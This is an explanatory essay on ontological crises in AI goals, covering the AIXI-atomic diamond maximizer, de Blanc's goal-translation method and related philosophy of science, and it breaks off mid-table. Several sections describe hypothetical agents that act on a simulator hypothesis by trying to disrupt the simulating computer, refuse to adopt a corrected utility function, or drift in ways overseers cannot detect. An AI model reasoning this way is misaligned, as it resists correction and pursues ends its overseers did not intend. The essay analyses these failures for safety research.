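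Classical physics gets some familiar facts wrong. For example, it implies that a hot object should give off unlimited energy as ultraviolet light. To keep the example simple, Yudkowsky therefore lets the programmers add special rules until their simulations match everything they have observed so far. He also gives the agent a fixed bridge rule, which converts the simulated light reaching a simulated camera into predicted camera data. The real universe in the story is the same as ours, except for one impenetrable computer powerful enough to run the agent.

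At first, AIXI-atomic does what its programmers want. Its leading hypothesis describes an ordinary atomic world, and the type-6 objects in that hypothesis correspond to real carbon atoms, so its plans produce real diamond. A test during this period would not reveal a fault.

### A computer made of atoms

The problem starts when the agent observes things that indivisible atoms can't explain, such as one element turning into another by radioactive decay. None of its hypotheses contains atoms with parts. The agent could keep the ordinary atomic world and store each surprising result as an exception. But its hypotheses also include atomic universes where an enormous computer made of atoms simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera.

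In the earlier comparison of atomic and nuclear physics, the better theory was 100 bits longer, and each result halved the atomic theory's probability relative to it. Suppose another 40 bits are enough to specify a computer made of atoms that runs the better physics. This simulator hypothesis is then 140 bits longer than the bare atomic theory. After 140 results the two are equally probable, and after 160 the simulator is about a million times more probable. AIXI-atomic comes to favor this hypothesis, which seems absurd to a modern reader, because every shorter explanation of the data involves physics it can't consider.

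The limit of 10¹⁰⁰ particles makes this step less certain. A straightforward simulation of n quantum particles, each with two basic states, stores 2ⁿ numbers, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰ once n reaches 333. Other methods need far less memory but much more time. The best hypothesis might therefore be a computer that only approximates what the camera will show. That would change the details of the simulator, but it wouldn't make the ordinary atomic world the best hypothesis again, because that hypothesis still needs a new exception for every anomaly.

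The utility function still works as written, counting the type-6 objects in the outer universe, where the imagined computer stands. According to this hypothesis, a diamond in the agent's laboratory is only a pattern in the computer's memory, so making one adds nothing to the count. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Yudkowsky writes that it isn't obvious what behaviour would follow. The agent might build enormous signs addressed to whoever runs the computer, or try to make the computer malfunction by giving it something difficult to simulate. Either project could consume a great deal of real matter and energy, and using it all would not lower the agent's count of diamond.

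### The premises

AIXI-atomic can't consider the true physics because its programmers excluded it. They could instead allow hypotheses with other kinds of physics and have the utility function return 0 wherever it finds no carbon. The agent could then believe in quantum physics, but it would still neglect real diamond if four premises hold.

1. The utility function takes states described in terms of atoms.
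2. The evidence moves nearly all the weight to models that have no such states.
3. For those models, the utility is undefined or the same for every outcome.
4. An agent that maximizes expected utility acts only on the hypotheses under which its choice makes a difference.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) applies similar reasoning to a system that learns its goal from examples. The programmers label each example with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others, and build a tool that finds the atoms in the system's first model of the world. When the system adopts a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no atoms. The system is then indifferent between all outcomes under its dominant hypothesis, so its actions depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

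The programmers make the first premise true when they write the utility function. It can also hold for goals that don't mention atoms. De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so this agent also loses its goal if its new model contains no atoms.

The second premise requires the agent to obtain evidence against atomic physics, and an agent with an unfortunate prior might never run the necessary experiments. The claim that a quantum model has no atomic states is also open to objection, since chemists use quantum mechanics to study atoms. Soares agrees that an accurate quantum model would contain systems that correspond to atoms, much as an atomic model contains systems that correspond to water, but he expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases. For instance,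 electrons spread over neighbouring atoms, so whether two atoms share a bond is partly a matter of degree. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the quantum model contains no objects in the format the utility function takes as input, which is true of any model in a different format.

Some goals refer to things that turn out not to exist. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, by the physicist Tegmark (2014), imagines an AI system that tries to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven and then discovers that there are no souls. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis by Pärnpuu (2016), gives a simpler example, the goal of finding Pärnpuu's sister when he has no sister. In those cases it is hard to say what the agent should do instead. With diamond, most people would quickly agree on the right answer, but the agent's utility function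 still gives the wrong one.

The third premise covers two failures. If the utility is literally undefined, the program may stop with an error, which is inconvenient but safe. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* likewise mentions an AI system that loses all ability to comprehend the world and so poses no threat. If the utility function instead returns a constant, the agent keeps running and planning, and what it does then depends on the fourth premise.

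### An agent that believes in quantum physics

The fourth premise follows from the arithmetic of averages. Suppose that the agent has ruled out the ordinary atomic world. Only two hypotheses remain, a quantum world and an atomic universe with a computer that simulates the same quantum world. The simulator hypothesis is 40 bits longer, so its weight p is about 2⁻⁴⁰, or roughly one in a trillion. Both predict the same percepts, so no experiment can change this ratio. Let D(a) be the number of diamonds that the agent expects action a to produce in the outer universe if the simulator hypothesis is true, and let c be the constant score of every quantum outcome. The expected utility of a is

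$$EU(a) = (1-p)\,c + p\,D(a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so only D(a) affects the agent's choice.

Every action, including making a real diamond, scores c under the quantum hypothesis. Under the simulator hypothesis, making a real diamond scores 0 because no diamond appears in the outer universe. Suppose another action has a 1 per cent chance of producing 10 diamonds in the outer universe, so D(a) is 0.1. This action is worth only 0.1 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, more than making a real diamond, but the agent chooses it because the two actions score the same under the quantum hypothesis.

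The choice is the same whichever way the programmers treat quantum worlds.

| Treatment of quantum worlds | Make a real diamond | Try to affect the outer universe |
|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 2⁻⁴⁰ |
| Score them 5 | 5(1 − p) | 5(1 − p) + 0.1 × 2⁻⁴⁰ |
| Drop them and rescale the rest | 0 | 0.1 |

AIXI-atomic corresponds to the last row, since it gives quantum worlds zero probability. Arbital notes that giving a world zero probability leads to the same behaviour as giving all its outcomes the same utility. AIXI-atomic can therefore be described as an agent that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. On a computer using standard 32-bit arithmetic, the agent in the middle row would treat the two actions as equal, because a difference of 0.1 × 2⁻⁴⁰ is too small to represent in a number close to 5.

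In Wyeth and Hutter's example of programs that stop printing, the treatment could change what the agent did, because a dangerous action made stopping more likely. Here, no action makes the universe more or less quantum-mechanical, so the quantum worlds have the same total weight whatever the agent does. Assuming the worst about them only adds another constant.

Forty bits is far too few to describe a whole computer and the universe around it, but a larger number gives the same result. If the simulator hypothesis were 4,000 bits longer, the second action would be worth 0.1 × 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, which is still more than 0.

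A longer history shows when the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the agent can either make 10 real diamonds for certain or take the 1 per cent chance of 10 diamonds in the outer universe. It starts with the ordinary atomic world, the quantum world (100 bits longer) and the simulator (140 bits longer). Each experimental result halves the weight of the atomic world relative to the other two.

| Results so far | Ordinary atomic world | Quantum world | Simulator | Better action |
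|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 7 × 10⁻⁴³ | Make real diamonds |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | Make real diamonds |
| 120 | 10⁻⁶ | about 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | Make real diamonds |
| 147 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | Try to affect the outer universe |

After 120 results, the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure that the world is quantum-mechanical, and it still makes real diamonds only because of the one-in-a-million chance that atoms are basic. Its programmers could easily conclude that the goal still worked under the new physics. At the 147th result, the agent abandons real diamonds, although its confidence in quantum physics has hardly changed since the 120th. AIXI-atomic would switch at the same result, because the two agents differ only in the weight of a hypothesis that neither acts on.

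A cap on utility doesn't prevent this switch. The cap limits how much an improbable hypothesis can contribute, but real diamond still scores zero in a quantum world, so even a tiny contribution decides the choice.

### Accidental matches

Utility might also vary across quantum outcomes. A function that searches for five 6s in a row could find that pattern in a quantum model by accident. Suppose the model stores field strengths at many points as a long string of digits. If the digits are roughly random, the pattern begins at about one position in 100,000, so a trillion digits would contain about ten million false carbon atoms.

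The agent would try to produce more of these. Since the quantum hypothesis has nearly all the weight, even a one-in-a-million chance of a single extra match is worth about ten million times as much as the action aimed at the outer universe. The agent would act on the real world, but it would arrange matter into whatever pattern makes its model store the most 6s, which need not look like diamond or anything else a person would want.

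The programmers could prevent this by having the function check the format of each model and return 0 if it isn't the expected one. But then all quantum outcomes score the same again, so the agent goes back to acting on the simulator hypothesis.

### Starting from quantum physics

A goal written in terms of quantum fields could fail in the same way as one written in terms of atoms if the next theory of physics has different basic objects. Yudkowsky accepts that a diamond maximizer built on quantum mechanics, rather than the physics of 1900, might not fail for this reason, but he replies that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and that something else may underlie them. Physicists also still lack a confirmed theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity.

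Tegmark is more confident about goals stated purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy or entropy. He writes that they are the only currently programmable goals guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI system becomes more intelligent. A physicist in 1900 might have said the same about arrangements of atoms. Particle arrangements are already a questionable example, because a state in quantum field theory need not contain a definite number of particles. Energy is a better one, since physicists have kept the concept through every change of theory since the 1840s. But Tegmark sees no reason to think that any goal of this kind would be desirable, so the more durable concepts don't help much.

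The agent's goal can also fail without any new physics. According to LessWrong, a real diamond maximizer would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered what lies beneath quantum fields. For example, a diamond crystal repeats a cell of eight atoms, so an agent could save memory by storing one cell and the number of repetitions. A function that counts stored type-6 objects would then return at most eight for a crystal with trillions of trillions of atoms, and making a larger crystal would no longer raise the agent's score.

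Programmers can avoid this by keeping the representation fixed or by updating the utility function whenever the representation changes. Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that such manual methods had so far kept the problem from arising in practice. These methods work only if people understand each new model well enough to find the valued objects in it, and act before the agent does.

### Why the agent doesn't reinterpret its goal

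Most people feel that a sensible agent that learned nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this reinterpretation to the rule that a new scientific theory must still explain familiar observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise every morning. Similarly, a new picture of the world should still let people value what they already valued.

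In AIXI, a theory that fails to reproduce old observations loses its weight under Bayes' rule. No part of the formula similarly adapts the agent's values to a new theory. The agent calculates expected utility with the function it has, so it does not switch from counting carbon atoms to counting six-proton nuclei.

The agent also would not replace its function, which its programmers now regret, even if it could. It would judge the replacement by its current function, which gives all quantum outcomes the same score. Under the simulator hypothesis, an agent with the new function would spend its time on real diamonds and give up the chance of diamonds in the outer universe. Switching therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2⁻⁴⁰ and no expected gain.

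Understanding what the programmers meant wouldn't help the agent either. Soares compares this with human evolution, which made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction. People who learn this don't conclude they should stop using contraceptives. An agent could likewise have a perfect theory of its programmers' intentions and use it only to predict what they will do next.

People seem to cope with changes in their picture of the world. The LessWrong post *ontological crisis in humans* suggests that they keep their everyday model and the values that go with it, and add rules for using physics in special situations, so they don't have to translate their values. One reader comments that learning that apples are made of atoms hasn't made them harder to eat. AIXI-atomic has no everyday model to keep, because its utility function is defined only over lists of atoms. Yudkowsky compares it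 with a person who learns that human beings are collections of atoms and despairs because no arrangement of atoms seems worth caring about.

Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) raises a different objection, that a mind whose utility function doesn't map coherently onto real physics will not function at all. Such an agent will probably never get what it wants, since the fundamental carbon it values doesn't exist. But AIXI's beliefs don't depend on its utility function, so the agent can still predict and plan as well as before. Trial and error wouldn't necessarily eliminate it either, because in the longer history above it does excellent work until the 147th result.

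A commenter on Arbital questions the choice of diamond as the example, arguing that it is so easy to describe that it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and specify which part of it is diamond. According to the commenter, everyone already agrees that this approach is a dead end for realistic goals. The commenter argues that a system that had learned from its percepts what a word refers to could use the same method again under a new physical theory, or its beliefs about the word might adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter adds that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, seemed to have reached the same objection independently.

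The objection is right that AIXI-atomic is evidence against fixed counting rules but doesn't show that a learned concept of diamond would fail in the same way. Soares considers it promising to have a system reinterpret its labelled examples whenever it finds a better model, but he thinks stating this precisely will take new ideas. Diamond may also make the task look easier than it is. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on the subject usually choose cases in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

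The agent could instead ask its programmers what to do, but it would first have to find them in its new model. If its instructions define a programmer as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, and the new model is made of quantum fields, it will not find any programmers.

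## Translating a goal from an old model of the world to a new one

An agent that can't find carbon or its programmers in its new model needs a rule for carrying its goal over from the old one. De Blanc proposed such a rule in 2011 and tried it on a small example. The programmer writes a utility function for one model that people understand, and an algorithm extends it to every other model the agent might come to believe. In practice this would happen before anyone switches the agent on, so the agent would start with a complete utility function and never have to accept a replacement that its current goal gives it reason to refuse.

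### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc works with finite-state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend on the model's current state. All the models share the same actions and possible readings.

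Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, with one column for each current state that lists the probabilities of the next state. Each column of the output matrix A lists the probabilities of the readings in one state. A model with n states, m actions and s readings therefore consists of m matrices of size n × n and one of size s × n.

Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function on the states of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀ and uses U ∘ φ as the new utility function, so the agent values a new state by translating it with φ and applying U to the result. If φ maps a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if two old states have utilities 10 and 0 and probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the new state has utility 7.

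De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. It should match the states one to one when the models differ only in those names, and come close to doing so when the models are nearly the same.

To measure how close a map comes, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other through these maps, which computer scientists call bisimulation. To predict an action's effect in the new model, we translate the current state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The readings should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

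De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

This is the average penalty, in bits, for predicting with Q when P is correct. If an outcome is certain and Q gives it a probability of 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit. At 1/4 it is 2 bits, and at 0 it is infinite. For two matrices, one adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps makes the following total as small as possible:

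$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, and those matrices can't be multiplied. The version here follows the paper's own description in words.)

### Four squares that turn out to be five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensor can tell the left end, the right end and "neither" apart, so the two middle squares look the same. The old model's matrices for stepping right and for the readings contain these rules:

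| Current square | Square after a step right | Reading in the current square |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second | Left end |
| Second | Third | Neither |
| Third | Fourth | Neither |
| Fourth | Fourth | Right end |

Each row of the table corresponds to one column in each matrix. For example, the second column of the matrix for stepping right has a 1 in its third place, because a step right from the second square leads to the third. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so U is (0, 0, 0, 1).

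The agent now learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end. One could also argue, less convincingly, for the square just before the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

De Blanc's program searched for the maps by hill-climbing. It started from random values and improved them in small steps until no small step helped, which can leave it with a solution that is only better than its neighbours. In the best result of ten runs, φ translated the new squares into old ones with these probabilities:

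| New square | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second map, φ⁻¹, translated the old squares into new ones:

| Old square | New first | New second | New third | New fourth | New fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
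| Second | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is again a column of the matrix. φ maps the new end squares to the old end squares, and the new second and fourth squares to the two old middle squares. The new middle square has no old counterpart, so φ splits it about equally between the two old middle squares.

Multiplying (0, 0, 0, 1) by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the goal "stand at the right end" carries over unchanged. The sensor helps because the new right end always produces the reading "right end", and only one old square produces that reading. Mapping the new right end to any other old square would add a penalty.

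If the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, U would be (0, 1, 0, 0) and its translation would be (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The method spreads the value of an old concept over the new ones it splits into, so the agent would go to the second square but treat the middle one as about half as good. It would slightly prefer being sure of reaching the middle square to having a 50% chance of reaching the second square and otherwise getting nothing.

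The goal "third square from the left" becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), which gives the full value to the fourth square. In a corridor of four, the third square from the left is also the second from the right, and U doesn't record which one the programmer meant, so a programmer who was counting from the left would get the wrong square.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old squares, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85. But the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours, because four states can't hold all the information in five. The agent still predicts with the five-square model, so the loss affects only its values.

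### Limits and criticisms of the method

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. A model of 100 switches, each on or off, has about 10³⁰ states, and a map between two such models has about 10⁶⁰ entries. The paper also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and an agent that gets new sensors or motors.

Scientists rarely need to search from scratch for a map from an old theory to a new one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules that relate its velocities to those in the older theory. An agent that discovers a new theory may learn from the same evidence how that theory connects to its predecessor.

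Soon after the paper appeared, a commenter in the 2011 discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why de Blanc uses a divergence that isn't symmetrical, and whether an agent using it would behave erratically as its models changed. The divergence is 1 bit when an even chance is used to approximate a certain outcome, but infinite when certainty is used to approximate an even chance. However, de Blanc's total measures both directions, so it is the same whichever model counts as the old one.

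Goals can still drift over repeated translations. Suppose the agent with the second-square goal later decides that the corridor has four squares after all. Translating the goal back with φ⁻¹ gives (0, 0.851, 0.142, 0) instead of the original (0, 1, 0, 0), even though the agent has returned to its original model. Designers can prevent this by storing the original utility function and always translating from it.

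Ignoring the names of states causes a more serious problem. Suppose a button toggles a lamp that none of the agent's sensors can detect. The states "on" and "off" then have the same structure, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that matches them correctly. An agent meant to keep the lamp on might end up trying to keep it off, even if its new model is identical to the old one. Comparing the agent's beliefs about the starting state would break the tie, but de Blanc's total doesn't include this comparison.

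Another difficulty arises when the new model is finer than the old one. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, and then learns that there are really 100 positions. If φ maps each block of ten new positions to one old position, positions 90 to 99 all have the same value, so the agent has no reason to go beyond 90. A probabilistic map can smooth the steps between blocks. But wanting smooth values is a further preference about how goals should extend to new cases, and the original utility function doesn't contain it.

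Another commenter in the 2011 thread considers the search for a specific algorithm "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions. The corridor example gives this view some support, since the method works very well for the right end, which the agent can see, but for the squares in between it relies on a choice nobody authorized.

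Stuart Armstrong considered in 2011 what might happen if a translation fails. Pärnpuu reproduces his ranking.

| Result of the crisis | Danger according to Armstrong |
|---|---|
| The agent can no longer understand the world | None, but very unlikely |
| Its utility function is scrambled, and it can't influence the value | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled, and it can influence the value | Very high, though people may notice |
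| The old utility function plus a lot of noise | Maximal, because the change is hard to detect |
| The old utility function plus a little noise | High, though some precautions may still work |

Critics doubt the second row because an agent with almost no influence over its utility might still gather resources for a tiny advantage, as AIXI-atomic does. Armstrong answered that he meant no influence at all, but an agent that considers every computable hypothesis will rarely be certain that it has none. The fourth row is more persuasive, because an agent that goes to a neighbouring square appears to work properly, while one that does something bizarre at least attracts attention.

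### Is carbon-14 carbon?

The diamond maximizer faces a real version of the split square. In nineteenth-century atomic theory, all atoms of an element had the same weight, and Dmitri Mendeleev arranged his periodic table mainly by weight. Weisberg, Needham and Hendry, in *Notes to Philosophy of Chemistry*, quote him as writing in 1869 that the atomic weight belongs to carbon and not to coal or diamond. A programmer who trusted this theory could have defined carbon by its weight of 12 or by its chemical behaviour, and expected both definitions to pick out the same atoms.

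Nuclear physics distinguishes carbon-12, which has six neutrons, from carbon-14, which has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but weighs about as much as ordinary nitrogen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry* (2011) describes how chemists dealt with such cases. In 1913 Frederick Soddy established that if elements are distinguished by atomic weight, several of them share a single place in the periodic table. He called them isotopes, from the Greek for "same place". Friedrich Paneth pointed out in 1916 that by that criterion a chemist could create any number of new elements by mixing isotopes in different proportions. In 1923 an international meeting of chemists decided to identify elements by atomic number, the number of protons, because the electrons that balance those protons determine how atoms combine.

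This was a good decision for chemistry, but it depended on what chemists wanted to explain. The philosopher Paul Needham argued in 2008 that isotopes can reasonably count as different substances, since they react at different rates. The effect is strongest in hydrogen. For example, heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, is poisonous.

De Blanc's method would classify carbon-14 by the readings it produces on the agent's instruments, regardless of why somebody wanted diamonds. If the only instrument tests chemical behaviour, φ maps carbon-14 to carbon because it produces the old readings for carbon. If the only instrument is a scale, φ maps it to nitrogen. With both, carbon-14 produces a pair of readings that neither old element should give, and the result depends on which instrument makes more errors.

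### Temperature, pain and planets

Philosophers of science have long studied how the concepts of one theory relate to those of another. In Ernest Nagel's classic 1961 account, two theories are connected by statements that later philosophers called bridge laws. For example, one bridge law is that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Bridge laws are different from the bridge rules of earlier sections, which concern percepts. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems of different difficulty, and that the easiest are those with a known bridge law.

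Even temperature needs more than one such law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that the molecules of a solid can only vibrate in place, so temperature there corresponds to a different average than in a gas. In a plasma it corresponds to something else, and a vacuum can have a temperature without containing any molecules. An agent that had only the law for gases and was told to keep a region at 20 degrees would have no defined goal once somebody pumped the gas out.

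Concepts with several physical counterparts are called multiply realizable, and the standard example is pain. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that humans and octopuses can both feel pain although their brains are very different, so pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state. Jerry Fodor added in 1974 that a bridge law linking pain to physical states would have to list many unrelated states joined by "or", and such a list is unlikely to appear in any real law of physics. Jaegwon Kim replied that local laws, one for each kind of structure, are enough for science.

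A utility function doesn't have to be a law of nature, so it can be a long list, provided the list is complete. De Blanc's map can also send many new states to one old state without splitting any state. It identifies a state by what leads to it, what it leads to and which readings it produces, much as functionalists define pain by its causes and effects. The map would therefore tend to classify a machine as being in pain if it reacts to damage as humans do. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether that is correct.

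Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend described a harder case in 1962. They called two theories incommensurable when they lack a common measure, for instance because the same words have different meanings in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which applied to the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and to the Earth but not the Sun in Copernicus's.

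Suppose an agent believes Ptolemy's astronomy and has the goal of photographing every planet. After it accepts Copernicus's, it could keep its old list, which includes the Sun and the Moon, or it could photograph whatever the new theory calls a planet, which adds the Earth and drops the Sun and the Moon. Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest form of the problem, because bridge laws and further observations are not enough and the agent must understand both theories. Kuhn himself insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared, and these two are easy to compare here. But an agent could understand both perfectly and still not know which set of photographs to take, because that depends on what the photographs are for.

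### Persons and the present moment

Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees to argue that rebinding, or redefining a goal's terms to fit a new model, can decide a question of value. Suppose an agent's goal is to protect persons, and its first model treats each person as a single unit without parts. It then learns that minds depend on brains, which have parts. Chimpanzees have many of the same brain areas as humans, though their frontal cortex is smaller. They can plan and show empathy, but they have no language with a recursive grammar.

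The agent could redefine a person as anything that plans and feels empathy, or also require language. Both definitions cover typical human adults, so those cases don't favour either. The agent could know every fact about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide whether to protect chimpanzees. A map like de Blanc's might count a chimpanzee as 0.4 of a person, but the number would reflect how well the old concept predicts the animal's behaviour, which is a poor guide to how much its welfare matters.

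Bayesian Investor imagines a case in which even the author doesn't know what to want. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds an AI system that cares only about people who exist now, and then dies. The system later has to make decisions about people in distant galaxies. According to relativity, observers who move at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now. The Earth's rotation carries a computer on the equator at about 460 metres per second. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, this can shift "now" by nearly four years in one direction and, half a day later, by nearly four years in the other. If the system uses its own motion to define the present, it could start caring about somebody born there in that period in the morning and stop by evening.

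The system could instead adopt one standard frame of reference for everyone. It could count only people whose birth it could already have observed, or exclude only those whose birthplace its signals could reach before they are born. It could also drop the rule and guess what the programmer would have chosen instead. Light crosses the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so the definitions based on time agree almost perfectly about everyone on Earth. The programmer's earlier use of the word "now" would therefore not favour one of them over another.

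### A formal core

One reply is that researchers can separate two tasks that these cases mix. If carbon-12 were the only isotope, the agent would still need to learn that the old carbon atom is a nucleus surrounded by electrons, and this step seems to involve no dispute about values. Yudkowsky suggests studying this step on its own, or looking for a rule that covers at least carbon-12, detects doubtful cases and refers them to the programmers.

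*Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities a model uses without observing them directly. The paper gives conditions under which one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable must account for all the dependence between the parts of a system, and some of those parts must be enough to determine it. For example, the temperature of the gas in a bottle can be worked out from a small sample, and once it is known, measuring one sample gives almost no further information about another. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee also holds approximately.

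The result shows that some concepts can survive a change of model without anyone choosing between translations. It doesn't cover the lamp in the sealed room, since nothing outside the room reveals the lamp's state. It also assumes that the agent's new theory doesn't make very different predictions from the old one.

Even the undisputed step contains a small value judgment. Arbital explicitly proposes a norm that if a valued thing turns out to consist of certain parts, those parts together inherit its value by default. Its example is somebody who values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. This person could keep valuing warmth under its new description or stop valuing it. Both choices are consistent, so consistency can't decide between them. Almost everybody would keep valuing warmth, which makes this a reasonable default for an artificial agent too. The default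 gives less guidance if the old concept of warmth also covered the heat of chili peppers, because the two kinds of heat have different physical causes.

In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong likewise says an old concept sometimes has one clear extension and sometimes several. He places changes of ontology and slightly unfamiliar surroundings at opposite ends of a continuum. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests extending a definition by using preferences about preferences, such as consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. If several extensions remain possible, it recommends a conservative mix of them.

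How well this works depends on how much harm a mistake would do. About 99 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-12, so a diamond maximizer that ignored the other isotopes would lose very little. An agent that protected only undisputed persons would give chimpanzees no protection. A conservative mix would sensibly avoid plans that are terrible under any plausible definition, but somebody still has to decide which definitions are plausible.

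### Ontological crises in humans

Wei Dai's post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* asks whether people know how to translate their own goals into a new model of the world. In its example, a robot collects spare change around a house, using a model made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes coins as input and the new model contains only particles.

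Wei Dai thinks human values resemble the robot's. Our everyday models treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic, and pain works almost like a label attached to a person. A human can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest, whereas an AI system that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of itself.

Losing faith in God is a common example of a human ontological crisis, but Wei Dai considers it a mild one, because a world of people and matter is very similar to one that also contains gods. Moving to a model made of particles is a much greater change. Evolution put our everyday models together haphazardly, so Wei Dai suspects there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness. In that case, some despair about values might be justified.

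One reader replies that the problem has too many solutions. If the robot only has to keep collecting change in its original house, a great many translations will work. This fits the examples of the corridor, the isotopes and the definitions of "now", each of which allowed several translations. Wei Dai's worry remains, though, because choosing one of many acceptable translations without a reason is also arbitrary.

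*Embedded Agency* (2019) is more optimistic, because people don't define their values at the lowest level of physics. This protects values from discoveries about what things are made of, but not from changes to everyday objects. Wei Dai mentions a future in which people have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds. Suppose someone who believes in equal votes makes a thousand copies of herself. The ordinary concept of a person developed when nobody could make copies, so it doesn't determine whether she and her copies should get one vote in total or 1,001.

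## Finding the valued object inside a learned model

De Blanc's map starts from an old model in which the goal is already defined. A programmer could instead describe the valued object before the agent has any model, and have the agent search whatever model it learns for something that fits the description. When the agent adopts a better model, it repeats the search. This avoids translating between models, but the description has to pick out the right object in a model that nobody has seen yet.

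### Utility from a single learned model

Hibbard designed an agent of this kind to solve the problem of the delusion box, which lets an agent replace its own percepts. He started from the fact that people care about things they can't currently perceive. When his dogs were out of sight and silent, he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from this that they were reasonably happy.

AIXI keeps every program that fits the evidence, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one:

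$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here h is the history, and the programs q may involve chance. For example, a program that prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the percepts 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. During a training period, the agent follows a temporary utility function that makes it gather evidence. It then switches to its permanent one,

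$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

where q₀ is the learned model and z is a possible history of the model's internal states. The agent can't observe z, so it averages over the possibilities.

Hibbard's first example is a world of three variables, each 0 or 1. The agent sees s and v but never r. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if exactly one of the previous r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 it comes out the opposite way. Without these reversals, the world either stays at three 0s or repeats a cycle of seven states:

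| Step | s (visible) | r (hidden) | v (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
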